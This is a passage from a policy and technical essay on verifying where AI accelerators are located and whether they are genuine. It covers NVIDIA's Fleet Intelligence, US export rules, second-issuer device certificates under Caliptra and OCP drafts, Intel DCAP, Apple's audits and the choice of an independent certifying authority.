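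On 30 November, the day before the first hearing, NVIDIA extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. The company said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a fair start for a service released in May, but NVIDIA's own cloud fleet contains hundreds of thousands of GPUs. It is also unclear from the total how many of the 100,000 can attest, or how many are in places where diversion is likely.

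NVIDIA's market power let it impose a tracking requirement in a single announcement, while Congress had been considering a tracking law since May 2025. Customers have little choice but to accept. Richard Rudometkin, of the server supplier International Computer Concepts, told Martin that if a promise to use the tool would help win approval for GPUs, "by all means, we're going to do it". An independent issuer with no chips to withhold would need a law to get customers to comply in the same way.

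NVIDIA can drop the requirement as easily as it imposed it. It has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what penalties it will apply, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. NVIDIA also chooses who is covered, and the requirement does not apply to American cloud companies or to foreign buyers that use their GPUs themselves instead of renting them out. Because NVIDIA decides both whether a customer has met the requirement and how many chips that customer can buy next year, a customer who disagrees with its decision may be reluctant to dispute it.

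### What the government could check for itself

The audience for the new requirement is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls within the Commerce Department. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes NVIDIA's press release as saying that the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". That wording suggests that the customer would show BIS the results. In TechRadar's account, NVIDIA does the verifying and BIS inspects. The technical description of May 2026 includes a downloadable report that an operator could give BIS, listing its GPUs and their current integrity status. The description does not mention a signature on the report, and without one an operator could edit the file before handing it over.

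Suppose BIS audits a neocloud in Malaysia that bought 2,000 Blackwell GPUs. The operator produces a report showing that all 2,000 passed that morning. If BIS gets the same report directly from NVIDIA, it can rule out editing by the operator, but it is still relying on NVIDIA's verdict. BIS could instead collect fresh evidence from each GPU and run the local verifier itself, though still with NVIDIA's data. If it found 2,000 valid signatures and 2,000 different identifiers, it would know that 2,000 genuine chips had responded that day.

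BIS would not know whether the chips were in Malaysia, because the operator could pass the nonces on to GPUs in another country. To check the location, BIS could measure signal delays from its own servers instead of relying on NVIDIA's. It also would not know whether these were the 2,000 GPUs that the neocloud had bought. For that it would need a list of the identifiers of the GPUs sold to that customer, which NVIDIA and the server makers are most likely to have.

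Even so, this kind of check would be better than visually inspecting racks. US prosecutors have accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of NVIDIA-powered servers to China. According to Tom's Hardware, the alleged scheme used dummy server shells, and the genuine hardware travelled on after inspections. A dummy shell would fail attestation because it cannot sign a nonce. Daily attestation would also make it harder to pass one inspection and move the hardware the next day. A smuggled chip would leave a gap in the record, and someone would have to ask whether it had broken, changed hands or left the country. Under NVIDIA's arrangement, the company that sold the chip is the first to see the gap.

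### Whom the law makes responsible

Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. The *Chip Security Act* (Rep. Huizenga's office, 2025) would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42–0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). A 28 June text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) allows a year and describes the goal more than the method. It would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted them to destinations of concern.

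*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Senate had put the Act into its version of the annual defence bill by November, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December, shortly before Huang testified, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the Act needed to enter the final bill, which both chambers still had to pass. Eastland reports that the Act will direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism".

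The words "inventory monitoring" could describe Fleet Intelligence fairly well. Under the Act, the Commerce Department sets the requirement, but requiring a mechanism does not determine who runs it. If Commerce accepted Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA would do the verifying under the new law much as it does now. The 2025 Senate bill went further by letting the Secretary of Commerce verify locations directly and keep records of each exported product, according to PolicyRisk's summary. With that power, BIS could build the list of identifiers that it lacks in the Malaysian example. The March 2026 version would also require manufacturers to share credible information about possible diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. That requirement works only if manufacturers look for such information.

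Chinese companies had been renting computing power on restricted chips in other countries, which involved no export to China. On 19 November 2026, BIS closed much of this gap with a separate interim final rule, which is already in force and which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) summarises. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre that will give certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the rule's measure of computing power. That threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and to access by companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries.

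The rule makes suppliers and data centres responsible for the checking. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. It must find out whether the data centre's customers fall under the restriction, and must keep records of the data centre's checks. If a data centre refuses to answer, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping. After delivery, a data centre that starts serving a restricted customer above the threshold must itself get permission. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the rule also covers renting to a company outside China that trains models for a Chinese user.

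Attestation would help little with these questions. It could confirm how many chips a data centre has, and so whether it could exceed the threshold, but a GPU's signed report does not identify the tenant or the tenant's parent company. The law firms' summaries of the rule mention no attestation requirement. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, which, according to National Law Review, list the product, quantity, parties and destination. The listed items do not include identifiers for individual chips, so BIS could not use such a report to match a particular GPU to a sale.

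| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who must act | Who checks the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence requirement | Announced, without a timetable | Neoclouds outside the United States | NVIDIA |
| Chip Security Act | Approved for inclusion in the final defence bill; not yet law | The Commerce Department, then companies that export chips | Depends on the mechanism that Commerce accepts |
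| Remote-access rule | In force since 19 November | Suppliers and data centres | No attestation; suppliers keep records about customers |

NVIDIA has said it will apply the remote-access rule worldwide. Under all three measures, the US government relies heavily on the manufacturer to police its own customers.

### The home government and the backdoor dispute

Foreign governments also have reason to worry about an American issuer because the US government could order NVIDIA to revoke the certificates of chips in a particular country, or to sign firmware that reveals more than the chips' owner expects. They have to plan for this even if it never happens.

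NVIDIA and the US government also appear close, and neither can easily dispel that impression. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Trump and Vice President Vance pressed NVIDIA's directors to reinstate Huang after he resigned in November, and that the directors did so. It also relays a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until NVIDIA's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. An official in Beijing may therefore doubt that NVIDIA is independent of Washington, and an American senator may worry that NVIDIA has too much influence over the government.

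China's top cybersecurity regulator has asked NVIDIA whether location features could act as backdoors that give the United States access to secure systems, TRT World reported in December 2025. NVIDIA denied this in August, saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2025). It argued that such features would give hackers a way in. NVIDIA repeated the denial when it announced the monitoring service in December, and added that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology.

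That denial is compatible with Fleet Intelligence, which the customer installs on the server and can remove. TechSpot noted at the launch that the service could show NVIDIA where a GPU was running but could not switch it off. The distinction matters less to a neocloud that must keep the software to continue buying chips. Revocation raises a similar problem, because a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA has revoked can still compute but no longer passes attestation. If the cloud company's customers or its contract with NVIDIA require a pass, the company may be unable to rent out the chip.

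No certificate can settle the dispute about backdoors, because a certificate does not show what the firmware does. A certificate for the same key from a Chinese issuer would not help, since the chip would still run NVIDIA's code. The regulator would need to examine the source code and the chip design, most of which NVIDIA keeps closed. An independent American authority would not reassure the regulator either, because the US government could give that authority orders too.

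### The reach of a single failure

If one company certifies nearly every important accelerator, a single failure can affect them all. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy made a related argument against the Senate's Chip Security Act. It argued that manufacturers would sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so an attacker who found a flaw in the security mechanism might obtain location data from chips in sensitive government and military systems, or even disable them. This argument concerns a tracking mechanism in the chip. A flaw in the Fleet Intelligence agent would affect only the machines that run it, whereas a flaw in the firmware could affect every chip of the same generation.

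The certificate chain limits some of the damage from a stolen key. An attacker who stole one provisioner authority's signing key could make false certificates in that authority's name, but NVIDIA could revoke the authority without replacing the root. Theft of the root key would be far worse, because every verifier would have to replace its stored copy of the root certificate.

Adding issuers can raise or lower this risk, depending on whether verifiers accept any one issuer's certificate or require all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each issuer has a 1% chance each year of losing control of its signing key, and that the losses are independent. With NVIDIA alone, the yearly chance that an attacker can certify a fake chip is 1%. If verifiers accept a certificate from either of two issuers, the attacker needs only one key, and the chance rises to 1.99%. If verifiers require both certificates,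 the attacker needs both keys, and the chance falls to 0.01%, but sound chips would fail verification whenever either issuer was unavailable or refused to sign. A flaw in NVIDIA's firmware would affect genuine chips under all three arrangements.

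## How to add a certificate from a second issuer

A verifier can ask for certificates from two issuers only if the second issuer has a sound way to certify a key inside a chip that it did not make. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, is drafting a specification for this, called device identity provisioning. The draft's four named contributors work for AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom.

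In the draft's basic case, a data-centre operator receives a chip with a manufacturer's certificate and issues a second one that leads to the operator's own root key. A tenant who leases the chip can do the same, and so could a regulator or an independent laboratory, since the draft sets no conditions on who may issue. One chip can hold certificates from several issuers, and each verifier asks for the one it trusts. Issuing their own certificates would also let operators with devices from many vendors check every device against a single root key.

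### Which key to certify

A chip can have several identity keys, so the issuer has to choose which one to certify. The best-documented example is Caliptra, an open-source security block that chip makers build into their designs. CHIPS Alliance (2024), which maintains Caliptra, reports that Google, Microsoft and AMD have committed to using it in cloud or server chips, and that its intended scope includes data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA contributed to the specification, but its GPUs do not necessarily contain Caliptra.

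Caliptra computes its keys in stages, starting from a secret number that the manufacturer burns into fuses. Each stage mixes in another input, so a change at one stage alters that stage's key and every later one.

| Key | What goes into it | What stops a certificate for it from working |
|---|---|---|
| Factory identity key (IDevID) | The factory secret | Nothing that the owner can change |
| Local identity key (LDevID) | The factory secret and random bits in fuses that the owner can set | New bits in the owner's fuses |
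| Early-firmware key (FMC alias) | All of the above, the first changeable firmware, the security settings and the owner's firmware-signing key | A change to any of these |
| Runtime key (RT alias) | All of the above and the runtime firmware | Any of these changes, including an ordinary runtime update |

### Enrolment, step by step

Suppose an operator wants to certify a newly delivered accelerator that contains Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* gives the steps for this, based on the Open Compute Project's draft. The operator and the chip communicate through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard set of messages that devices use to identify themselves.

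1. The operator runs an ordinary attestation using the manufacturer's certificate. This certificate sits in slot 0 of the chip's certificate store, which the manufacturer can fill only once, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Common Commands*.
2. If the operator wants a fresh local identity key, it burns random bits into the owner's fuses and restarts the chip.
3. The operator asks which keys the chip has and which slots belong to whom. Caliptra offers three keys for outside certification, all those in the table except the factory identity key. By default, slot 2 belongs to the owner and slot 3 to the tenant.
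4. The operator chooses a key, in this case the local identity key, and asks for a certificate request. It includes a nonce.
5. The chip returns the request in a signed envelope. The operator follows the envelope's signature up to the manufacturer's root key, checks the nonce and considers any other evidence that this is the chip it bought.
6. The operator issues a certificate and sends it to the chip, which stores it in slot 2. The operator reads the slot back to make sure.
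7. From then on, a verifier that trusts the operator names slot 2 when it requests evidence. A verifier that trusts the manufacturer names slot 0.

Chips have little storage, so the Open Compute Project does not require them to hold the intermediate certificates between the issuer's root and the chip's own certificate. Verifiers have to get the intermediate certificates elsewhere.

Storing the certificate needs more protection than the other steps. CHIPS Alliance warns that an attacker with unrestricted access to the slots could wear out the chip's memory by writing to it repeatedly, install a false certificate, or lock the rightful user out of a slot. Caliptra therefore accepts a new certificate only from someone with the right credential for that slot. CHIPS Alliance rejected the simpler design of loading every certificate in a secure room and then locking the chip, because owners resell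 chips and tenants usually arrive when a chip is already in service.

Caliptra has credentials for the vendor, the owner and the tenant, but none for a regulator. Slot 1 is free, but a regulator could use it only with the owner's help or a design change. The regulator could also keep its certificates in its own database. When a Caliptra chip attests through slot 0, the certificate chain includes the local identity key, so the regulator's verifier could look up that key in the database. The developer then could not delete or overwrite the regulator's certificate.

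### Why the ordinary request command is not enough

SPDM already has a command, GET_CSR, that asks a device for a certificate request. The request contains a public key, and the device signs it with the matching private key. The signature proves that the sender holds that private key, but not that the key is inside a chip. A dishonest operator could intercept the command, generate a key pair on a laptop and send back a valid request. If the issuer accepted the request, the operator would have a genuine certificate for a key stored on the laptop.

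The Open Compute Project proposes a new command that makes the chip add a second signature to the request. The chip puts the request in a token with the issuer's nonce and a list of what the key was derived from, such as the owner's fuses or the early firmware. It then signs the token with an attestation key that already has a certificate. At first enrolment, that certificate comes from the manufacturer. The laptop could produce the request but not the signed token. Some chips cannot use every identity key to sign a request, so the draft lets them fill the request's own signature with zeros. In that case, the issuer has to rely on the chip's claim that it holds the private key.

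The same weakness exists outside data-centre hardware. *Use of Remote Attestation with Certification Signing Requests*, an IETF draft by Ounsworth, Tschofenig and colleagues (2024), proposes a way to attach attestation evidence to certificate requests in general, so that an issuer can learn, for instance, whether the private key sits in secure hardware. The weakness can also arise at the factory. CHIPS Alliance warns that with Caliptra 1.0, someone between the chip and the manufacturer's signing equipment could replace the chip's request with their own. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of the chip's request.

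An envelope shows that a genuine chip answered, but not which one. An operator could forward the issuer's messages to a real accelerator in another building or country and get that one certified instead. An issuer that enrols chips remotely cannot rule this out from the signatures. An outside body would therefore do better to connect its own equipment directly to each chip.

### What the draft leaves open

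The Open Compute Project lists device identity provisioning among its works in progress. As of January 2026, the draft defined the new request command in detail but had only a placeholder for how to discover a chip's keys. It named the SPDM mechanism for storing a certificate and for selecting one later, but did not yet give the details. It also mentioned that an operator may have other signals of a chip's authenticity, without listing any. The text required a nonce in the envelope, but the formal definition of the format marked it as optional. An issuer should insist on a nonce, because without one an old envelope would pass as new.

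The section on confidential computing was empty, which matters for AI accelerators because NVIDIA's GPUs attest as part of confidential computing. Revocation was out of scope.

Caliptra's guide fills some of these gaps, for example by defining a message for finding out who each slot belongs to, but another chip maker could fill them differently. Support also varies within Caliptra. The main specification, whose last major revision dates from July 2025, does not provide certificate requests for the local identity, early-firmware and runtime keys, and leaves owners to use "proprietary flows". By June 2026, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra SPDM VDM Commands* included an optional command to export a certificate request attested by the chip. A buyer who wants a second issuer should therefore ask for this feature before ordering. OpenPRoT, another open firmware project, also includes owner identity provisioning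 in its scope, so support may spread.

### What the second certificate buys

The operator needs to trust the manufacturer's certificates only at enrolment. Suppose an operator enrols 1,000 accelerators in March, and thieves steal one of the manufacturer's signing keys in September. A verifier that relies on the manufacturer's root could then accept fakes until the manufacturer revoked the affected authority, and afterwards it might reject genuine chips that the same authority had certified. A verifier that relies on the operator's root can keep accepting the 1,000 chips. The operator's root offers no added protection for chips delivered in October, because the operator would have to enrol them using certificates that the thieves can now forge. The March enrolments would be in doubt only if the theft had happened before March and nobody had noticed.

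Because the two certificates are independent, a verifier that checks only the operator's certificate will not find out if the manufacturer revokes a chip's certificate over a leaked key. OpenTitan is an open-source security chip on which owners can also certify a key of their own. According to its documentation, *Device Attestation*, the owner is expected to keep a registry linking each chip's factory identity to its owner identity, so that the owner can trace a revocation by the manufacturer to the right chip and act on it.

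Certifying the local identity key also guards against someone who copied the factory secret before delivery. That person can use the secret to compute the factory identity key on any computer and impersonate the chip. They cannot compute the local identity key, because it also depends on random bits that the owner burned into the fuses after the secret was copied.

This defence is weak at enrolment, when the thief could use the copied factory key to put a valid signature on a false local identity key. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners not to rely on the factory identity alone at enrolment, and not to use it to accept another local identity key later unless the chip is enrolled again. Technicians might enrol chips over a direct cable on an isolated network and check serial numbers against delivery records. The fuses also hold only 32 bytes in total and nobody can reset them, so a second-hand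 buyer may find none left to set. They do not protect against someone who reads them during a later repair.

These designs rely on the owner being honest, because their purpose is to protect the owner. An inspector checking a developer cannot rely on that. If the developer owns the accelerators and issues the second certificate, the certificate is no stronger evidence than the developer's own statement. The inspector would need a certificate from another issuer that enrolled the chips without relying on the developer's staff or equipment.

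An issuer can also make a certificate depend on firmware by certifying the early-firmware or runtime key. A tenant might examine a chip's early firmware, approve it and certify the key computed from it. If the operator later installed different early firmware, the chip would compute a different key, and the tenant's certificate would automatically stop matching. The Open Compute Project calls this deactivation. But if the operator reinstalls the old firmware, the certificate works again, even if someone has since found a flaw in that version. An issuer needs a separate mechanism to withdraw a certificate permanently.

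An operator with 10,000 chips and four runtime updates a year would have to issue 40,000 new certificates annually if it certified the runtime key, but only 10,000 in total if it certified the local identity key, because those are issued once. The local identity key is probably the better default for an outside issuer, which can compare firmware measurements with reference values at each check anyway.

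### What the vendor can still do through firmware

The manufacturer can still sign firmware that makes a genuine chip misreport, whoever issued the chip's certificate. In IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* (2018), the firmware's "owner" is whoever controls what may run on a device, and that party also controls the device's security. Neither buying the chip nor certifying its key gives someone this control.

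Enrolment has the same weakness. In Caliptra, the runtime firmware signs the envelope around a certificate request. Dishonest firmware could sign an envelope around a request for a key held on a laptop, and the second issuer could not detect this from the signature. The manufacturer could therefore get fake chips certified, even though the second issuer exists to catch them.

A certificate that depends on the firmware protects against some of this. If the manufacturer released harmful early firmware after enrolment, the key would change and the certificate would fail. It would still work if the firmware was already harmful when the issuer examined it, or if the fault lay in the permanent code that takes the first measurement.

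A chip can go further and require a second signature on its firmware. Caliptra's firmware carries both the vendor's signature and the owner's, and if the chip's fuses hold a fingerprint of the owner's public key, Caliptra will not start firmware that lacks either one. The vendor then cannot replace this firmware alone. The owner's signature is only as useful as their review of the code, which is feasible for Caliptra because its source code is public. NVIDIA's GPU firmware is closed, so a second signer would be approving code they could not read. In OpenTitan, the chip's maker signs the earliest changeable code and the owner signs what runs after it, so the owner still has to trust the maker's code.

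### How Intel gave up judging every attestation

Intel has already moved one of the five attestation jobs to its customers, and its experience shows how much can stay with the manufacturer afterwards. Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature of some Intel processors, runs a program in a protected area called an enclave. Originally, a relying party sent an enclave's evidence to an Intel web service, which checked that the signature came from a member of a valid group of processors and returned a verdict.

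Large companies and service providers wanted to run their own attestation services. In December 2018, Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* announced a set of tools called Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). *Supporting Third Party Attestation for Intel® SGX* (Scarlata, Johnson and colleagues) explains that these tools let others build an attestation service on ordinary public-key signatures. Intel's *Orientation Guide* (2019) gives customers' reasons for wanting one. Some ran networks that could not reach the internet, and some did not want to leave trust decisions to another company. Distributed applications benefited from not having a single point of verification. Other customers had requirements that conflicted with the anonymity of the group signatures.

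When a data centre using DCAP installs processors, it fetches their certificates and other data from Intel and stores copies locally. Its own verifier checks evidence against these copies, so Intel takes no part in individual checks and doesn't learn that they happened. The data centre or its customer decides how to treat a processor that lacks the latest security updates.

| Job | Intel's original service | DCAP |
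|---|---|---|
| Certifying device identity | Intel | Intel |
| Signing the software that produces evidence | Intel | Generally Intel |
| Publishing reference values for the processor | Intel | Intel, from stored copies |
| Judging evidence | Intel | The data centre or relying party |
| Reporting revocation | Intel | Intel, from stored copies |

Intel's documents confirm this division. Intel describes the data behind DCAP attestations as "generated and signed by Intel", and it issues both the processor certificates and the revocation lists covered by its *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4*. According to Intel's description of the local storage service, the enclave that signs the evidence is also "generally signed by Intel". DCAP therefore does not create a second issuer, and Intel's position is much the same as NVIDIA's when a customer uses NVIDIA's local verifier.

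DCAP has since replaced the original service. Intel's third-generation Xeon Scalable server processors supported only DCAP, and Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID* records that the original service closed on 2 April 2025. In 2018 Intel had no plans to build a DCAP-based service, but its *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* now describes Intel Trust Authority as an alternative for customers who would rather not run a verifier.

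Anyone who runs a verifier still depends on Intel. In 2025, Kimura of Datachain noticed that the certificate behind some of Intel's signed data would expire on 21 May. Datachain could judge evidence by its own rules, but it could not renew that certificate. Its system checked expiry dates strictly, so Kimura asked on Intel's support forum whether a replacement was coming. Intel replied that it had issued one that day.

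According to documentation from another company, Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, Intel also knows the root secret from which each processor's certified private key is derived. If so, Intel could in principle compute that private key and sign evidence for a processor that was not there. A second issuer's certificate for the same key would not prevent this. A key that also depended on bits the owner burned in after delivery, as Caliptra's local identity key does, would be much harder for the manufacturer to reproduce.

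## How to choose and equip an independent authority

A developer that certifies its own accelerators gives an inspector only its own word, and a manufacturer may lose a customer by reporting where its chips really are. If neither should be the second issuer, the job falls to someone else, ideally a disinterested body. Five questions help an inspector judge whether a given body qualifies.

1. *Who pays it?* A body that lives on fees from chip makers loses income when it refuses to sign.
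2. *Who can order it to sign or refuse?* It may be a minister, a parent company or an influential member. The law or charter behind the body usually shows who can dismiss its head.
3. *What does it lose by issuing a false certificate?* It might lose customers, its licence or a lawsuit. If it loses nothing, the inspector is relying on the conscience of its staff.
4. *Can it inspect chips and firmware for itself?* If not, it can only repeat what the manufacturer tells it.
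5. *Who audits it, and who may rely on the result?* Without an outside audit, nobody can check its answers to the other four.

A university laboratory with no industry ties might pass the first three tests and still be useless as an issuer, because no chip maker would let it into the factory. A firm hired by a chip maker may have excellent access, but it depends on the chip maker for its fee. Existing arrangements have handled this conflict in different ways, but none has resolved it completely.

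### Apple's outside observer

Apple built Private Cloud Compute to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It makes the chips in the original servers, runs the servers and issues their certificates, so it is far from a disinterested issuer. But it has let outsiders watch part of the process.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, describes the checks a server must pass before it gets a certificate. At the factory, Apple lists each server's components, photographs them at high resolution, seals the case and activates a switch that detects tampering. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams cross-check data from independent sources while a "third-party observer not affiliated with Apple" monitors them. Users' devices do not send data to a server without a valid certificate.

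An observer in that position could notice a skipped check or a broken seal. But Apple does not name the observer, or say that the observer can stop a certificate or signs any statement, so outsiders have only Apple's word that the observer was there and was satisfied.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young has published more, though it does not say in its reports whether it was also the observer. Ernst & Young's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) covers the year to 30 April 2026. Members of three separate Apple teams had to take part in every signing session. They used a software toolkit that ran five checks on each server and sent requests to signing hardware that Apple keeps offline. Some sessions covered thousands of servers. Another control confirmed that the signing hardware had issued no certificates outside the sessions. The toolkit can also print each query it makes about a single server,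 so that an auditor can repeat the check by hand.

Ernst & Young signed an opinion that Apple's controls were effective. It did not sign any server's certificate, and the published opinion does not give the number of servers it examined. The opinion also excludes physical security at three companies that house some of the servers. For those sites, Apple reads the companies' own audit reports once a year.

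The firm accepts almost no responsibility towards outsiders. It wrote the report for Apple, members of Apple's security research programme and Apple's business customers. Any other reader must agree that they "may not rely on" it and must give up any claim against the firm. A regulator that trusted the report and was deceived would have no remedy, although the firm's reputation would suffer.

Audits of this kind also arrive late. Ernst & Young's *2025 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* covers the year to 31 July 2025, but the firm did not sign it until 4 February 2026. A false certificate from the start of that year could have gone unreported for 18 months. The next report came sooner, eight weeks after its period ended.

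Neither audit reports a failure of the hardware checks. *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, describes a flaw, since fixed, in software that runs as the server starts. The flaw involved configuration files that attestation did not measure, so a server with a valid certificate and approved software could still have been vulnerable, and someone watching the hardware checks could not have known.

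In 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres and NVIDIA's GPUs, which made it a customer with its own reasons to doubt the operator and the chip maker. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. For components that an attacker could use to extract user data, Apple bases software attestation on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors. A public authority could adopt both measures. The announcement does not mention an outside observer at Google's sites.

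### Firmware reviews under SAFE

Apple's observer watched hardware checks. The closest precedent for firmware is the *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (SAFE), a review programme launched in 2023 by the Open Compute Project, the industry group behind the draft on second certificates. SAFE lets a device maker pick a reviewer from an approved list. The two agree on the scope of the review, and the reviewer reads the source code for the chip's permanent code and its firmware.

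According to Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson of NCC Group (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, the maker may also have to provide circuit diagrams, board layouts and internal design documents, and make its engineers available. The basic review looks for flaws in the code. A more thorough one adds the boundaries between parts of the device, including attestation across those boundaries, and the most thorough adds physical attacks. On one recent job, NCC Group deliberately caused faults in a device's main chip to get past the firmware checks at start-up, and showed in a short time that such attacks were plausible.

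That is far better access than Gu and colleagues had when they reconstructed NVIDIA's system from the outside. The Open Compute Project lists GPUs among the devices whose firmware needs this kind of review.

The reviewer signs a short, machine-readable SAFE report. It names the maker and the device, identifies the firmware version by its hash, and lists each vulnerability with a severity score. Kondziela and colleagues stress that the review does not produce a pass or fail, but the signed report does show that an outsider has reviewed that version's code, which a reference value alone cannot show. A verifier could require both a matching reference value and a SAFE report that lists no serious vulnerabilities. The detailed report normally stays confidential.

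SAFE does less well on the tests of motive. The device maker chooses the reviewer and presumably pays it, and nothing is published unless the maker asks. The maker can also hold back particular findings, or the whole report, while it fixes a fault, typically for up to 90 days. The reviewer may refuse to issue a report if the maker has withheld too much information, but it cannot publish a warning instead. Failures are also hard to count, because a maker can leave an embarrassing review unpublished.

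Reviewers have a reason to be careful, because each serves a one-year probation and the Open Compute Project can remove one that loses control of its signing key or endorses firmware with built-in passwords. A reviewer must not be controlled by a company it audits or have ties to a firm that sells vulnerabilities. However, the reviewers helped to write these rules. NCC Group worked on the testing methods and used them to audit the firmware of Caliptra, the open-source security block. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments* says that the company co-wrote the requirements for reviewers. The Open Compute Project's listed contacts for the programme come from Google and Microsoft, which both buy and design chips. This is not improper, since few people have the expertise, but a body that wanted the trust of foreign governments would need a wider membership.

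In its first years, SAFE also had no list of what a secure device should do. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* reports that the Open Compute Project published one in January 2026, with separate requirements for each type of device.

### Licensed Common Criteria laboratories

Common Criteria is an older international standard for evaluating security products, including the chips in bank cards and passports. The manufacturer lists its product's security properties in a document and pays a licensed laboratory to test the product against it. Depending on the level of assurance, the laboratory may study the design and source code and attack sample chips. A national certification body, which has no product to sell, then reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to sign the certificate.

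The system has missed serious faults. In October 2017, researchers led by Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that a code library in Infineon's security chips generated weak keys, so that an attacker could work out some private keys from the public ones. Products with Common Criteria certificates had contained the fault since at least 2012. Estonia had to replace the certificates on roughly 750,000 identity cards. Any certificate for a device identity key depends on sound key generation, so an independent issuer that had relied on the laboratories' evaluations would have certified keys that an attacker could compute.

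An authority may not yet have many security certifications of AI accelerators to rely on. ANSSI (2025), the French cybersecurity agency that runs France's Common Criteria scheme, writes that confidential computing "lacks security certifications". It also warns that the technology cannot protect data against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. A developer under inspection administers its own machines, so an authority would have to test chips against this kind of attacker.

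Another difficulty is that a certificate covers one version of a product, while accelerator firmware changes several times a year. SAFE, which the Open Compute Project describes as lighter than Common Criteria, requires a review of every production version. Later reviews can focus on the changes, and IOActive expects this to cut code review work by 75–90%, though that is a forecast on a sales page.

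### Five candidates compared

| Candidate | Who would pay | Who could give it orders | Strongest case | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator | Taxpayers, or chip makers through a levy | Its own government | The law can compel companies to give it access | Other countries may see it as partial |
| Standards body | Its members | Its most influential members | It can write open rules that suit many manufacturers | It seldom inspects anything, and manufacturers may be members |
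| Commercial certifier or auditor | Usually the company it checks | Its owners, with pressure from clients | It has the skills and a reputation to lose | It depends on repeat business |
| Cloud operator | The operator | Its own management | It handles every chip on delivery | It cannot credibly certify its own machines to an inspector |
| International agency | Member states | A board of member states | Rival governments might accept it | It does not exist yet, and states could block its inspections |

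*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) argues that government bodies are better placed than companies to pursue safety without commercial influence. A regulator can also demand factory access and firmware source code that a manufacturer would refuse to give a private laboratory. A regulator does less well on the third test, because government agencies rarely close after a mistake. The paper also warns that careless design could give governments new means of surveillance, so the law should limit a regulator to the data it needs to issue certificates.

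Standards bodies are good at agreeing on procedures for others to follow, so they should write the attestation procedure and leave another organization to issue the certificates. NIST, the American standards agency, has published a guide to checking that the components of laptops and servers are genuine, and has built and tested a working example. But the method relies on manufacturers to store the necessary information in each device. A standards body that issued certificates on that basis would be repeating the manufacturers' claims.

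A commercial certifier has a stronger reason to be careful than either of them, since a scandal could ruin it. But clients may prefer a lenient certifier, and certifiers know it. Ernst & Young's disclaimers and the device maker's control over SAFE reports both arise because the company under review is the client. A regulator that hired the same firms could demand the full findings and a right to rely on them.

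Cloud operators already do much of this work for their own protection. A former chief security officer of Microsoft's cloud and AI security group recalled that Azure had to assess every device and its firmware before deployment, which made it hard to keep up (IOActive, 2023). Microsoft also tries to verify the origin of its servers from the factory to the data centre. The operator's certificate is therefore useful to a tenant who worries about tampered chips, but not to an inspector who is checking the operator itself, or a developer that the operator owns or depends on.

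An international agency would be the natural choice for checking an agreement between rival countries, but it is the furthest from being ready. Its members would have to agree on its powers and admit its inspectors to factories and data centres that they consider sensitive. A country could also stop cooperating when an inspection mattered most.

For inspections within one country, the best choice is probably a regulator that hires commercial laboratories. The regulator would sign the certificates, choose the laboratories and pay them from a fixed levy on every accelerator sold, so neither would lose money by refusing a certificate. An auditor from outside the government should check the regulator and report its findings to anyone who relies on the certificates. This arrangement would not satisfy a rival government, which might want its own body to sign also.

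### What the authority needs in order to see for itself

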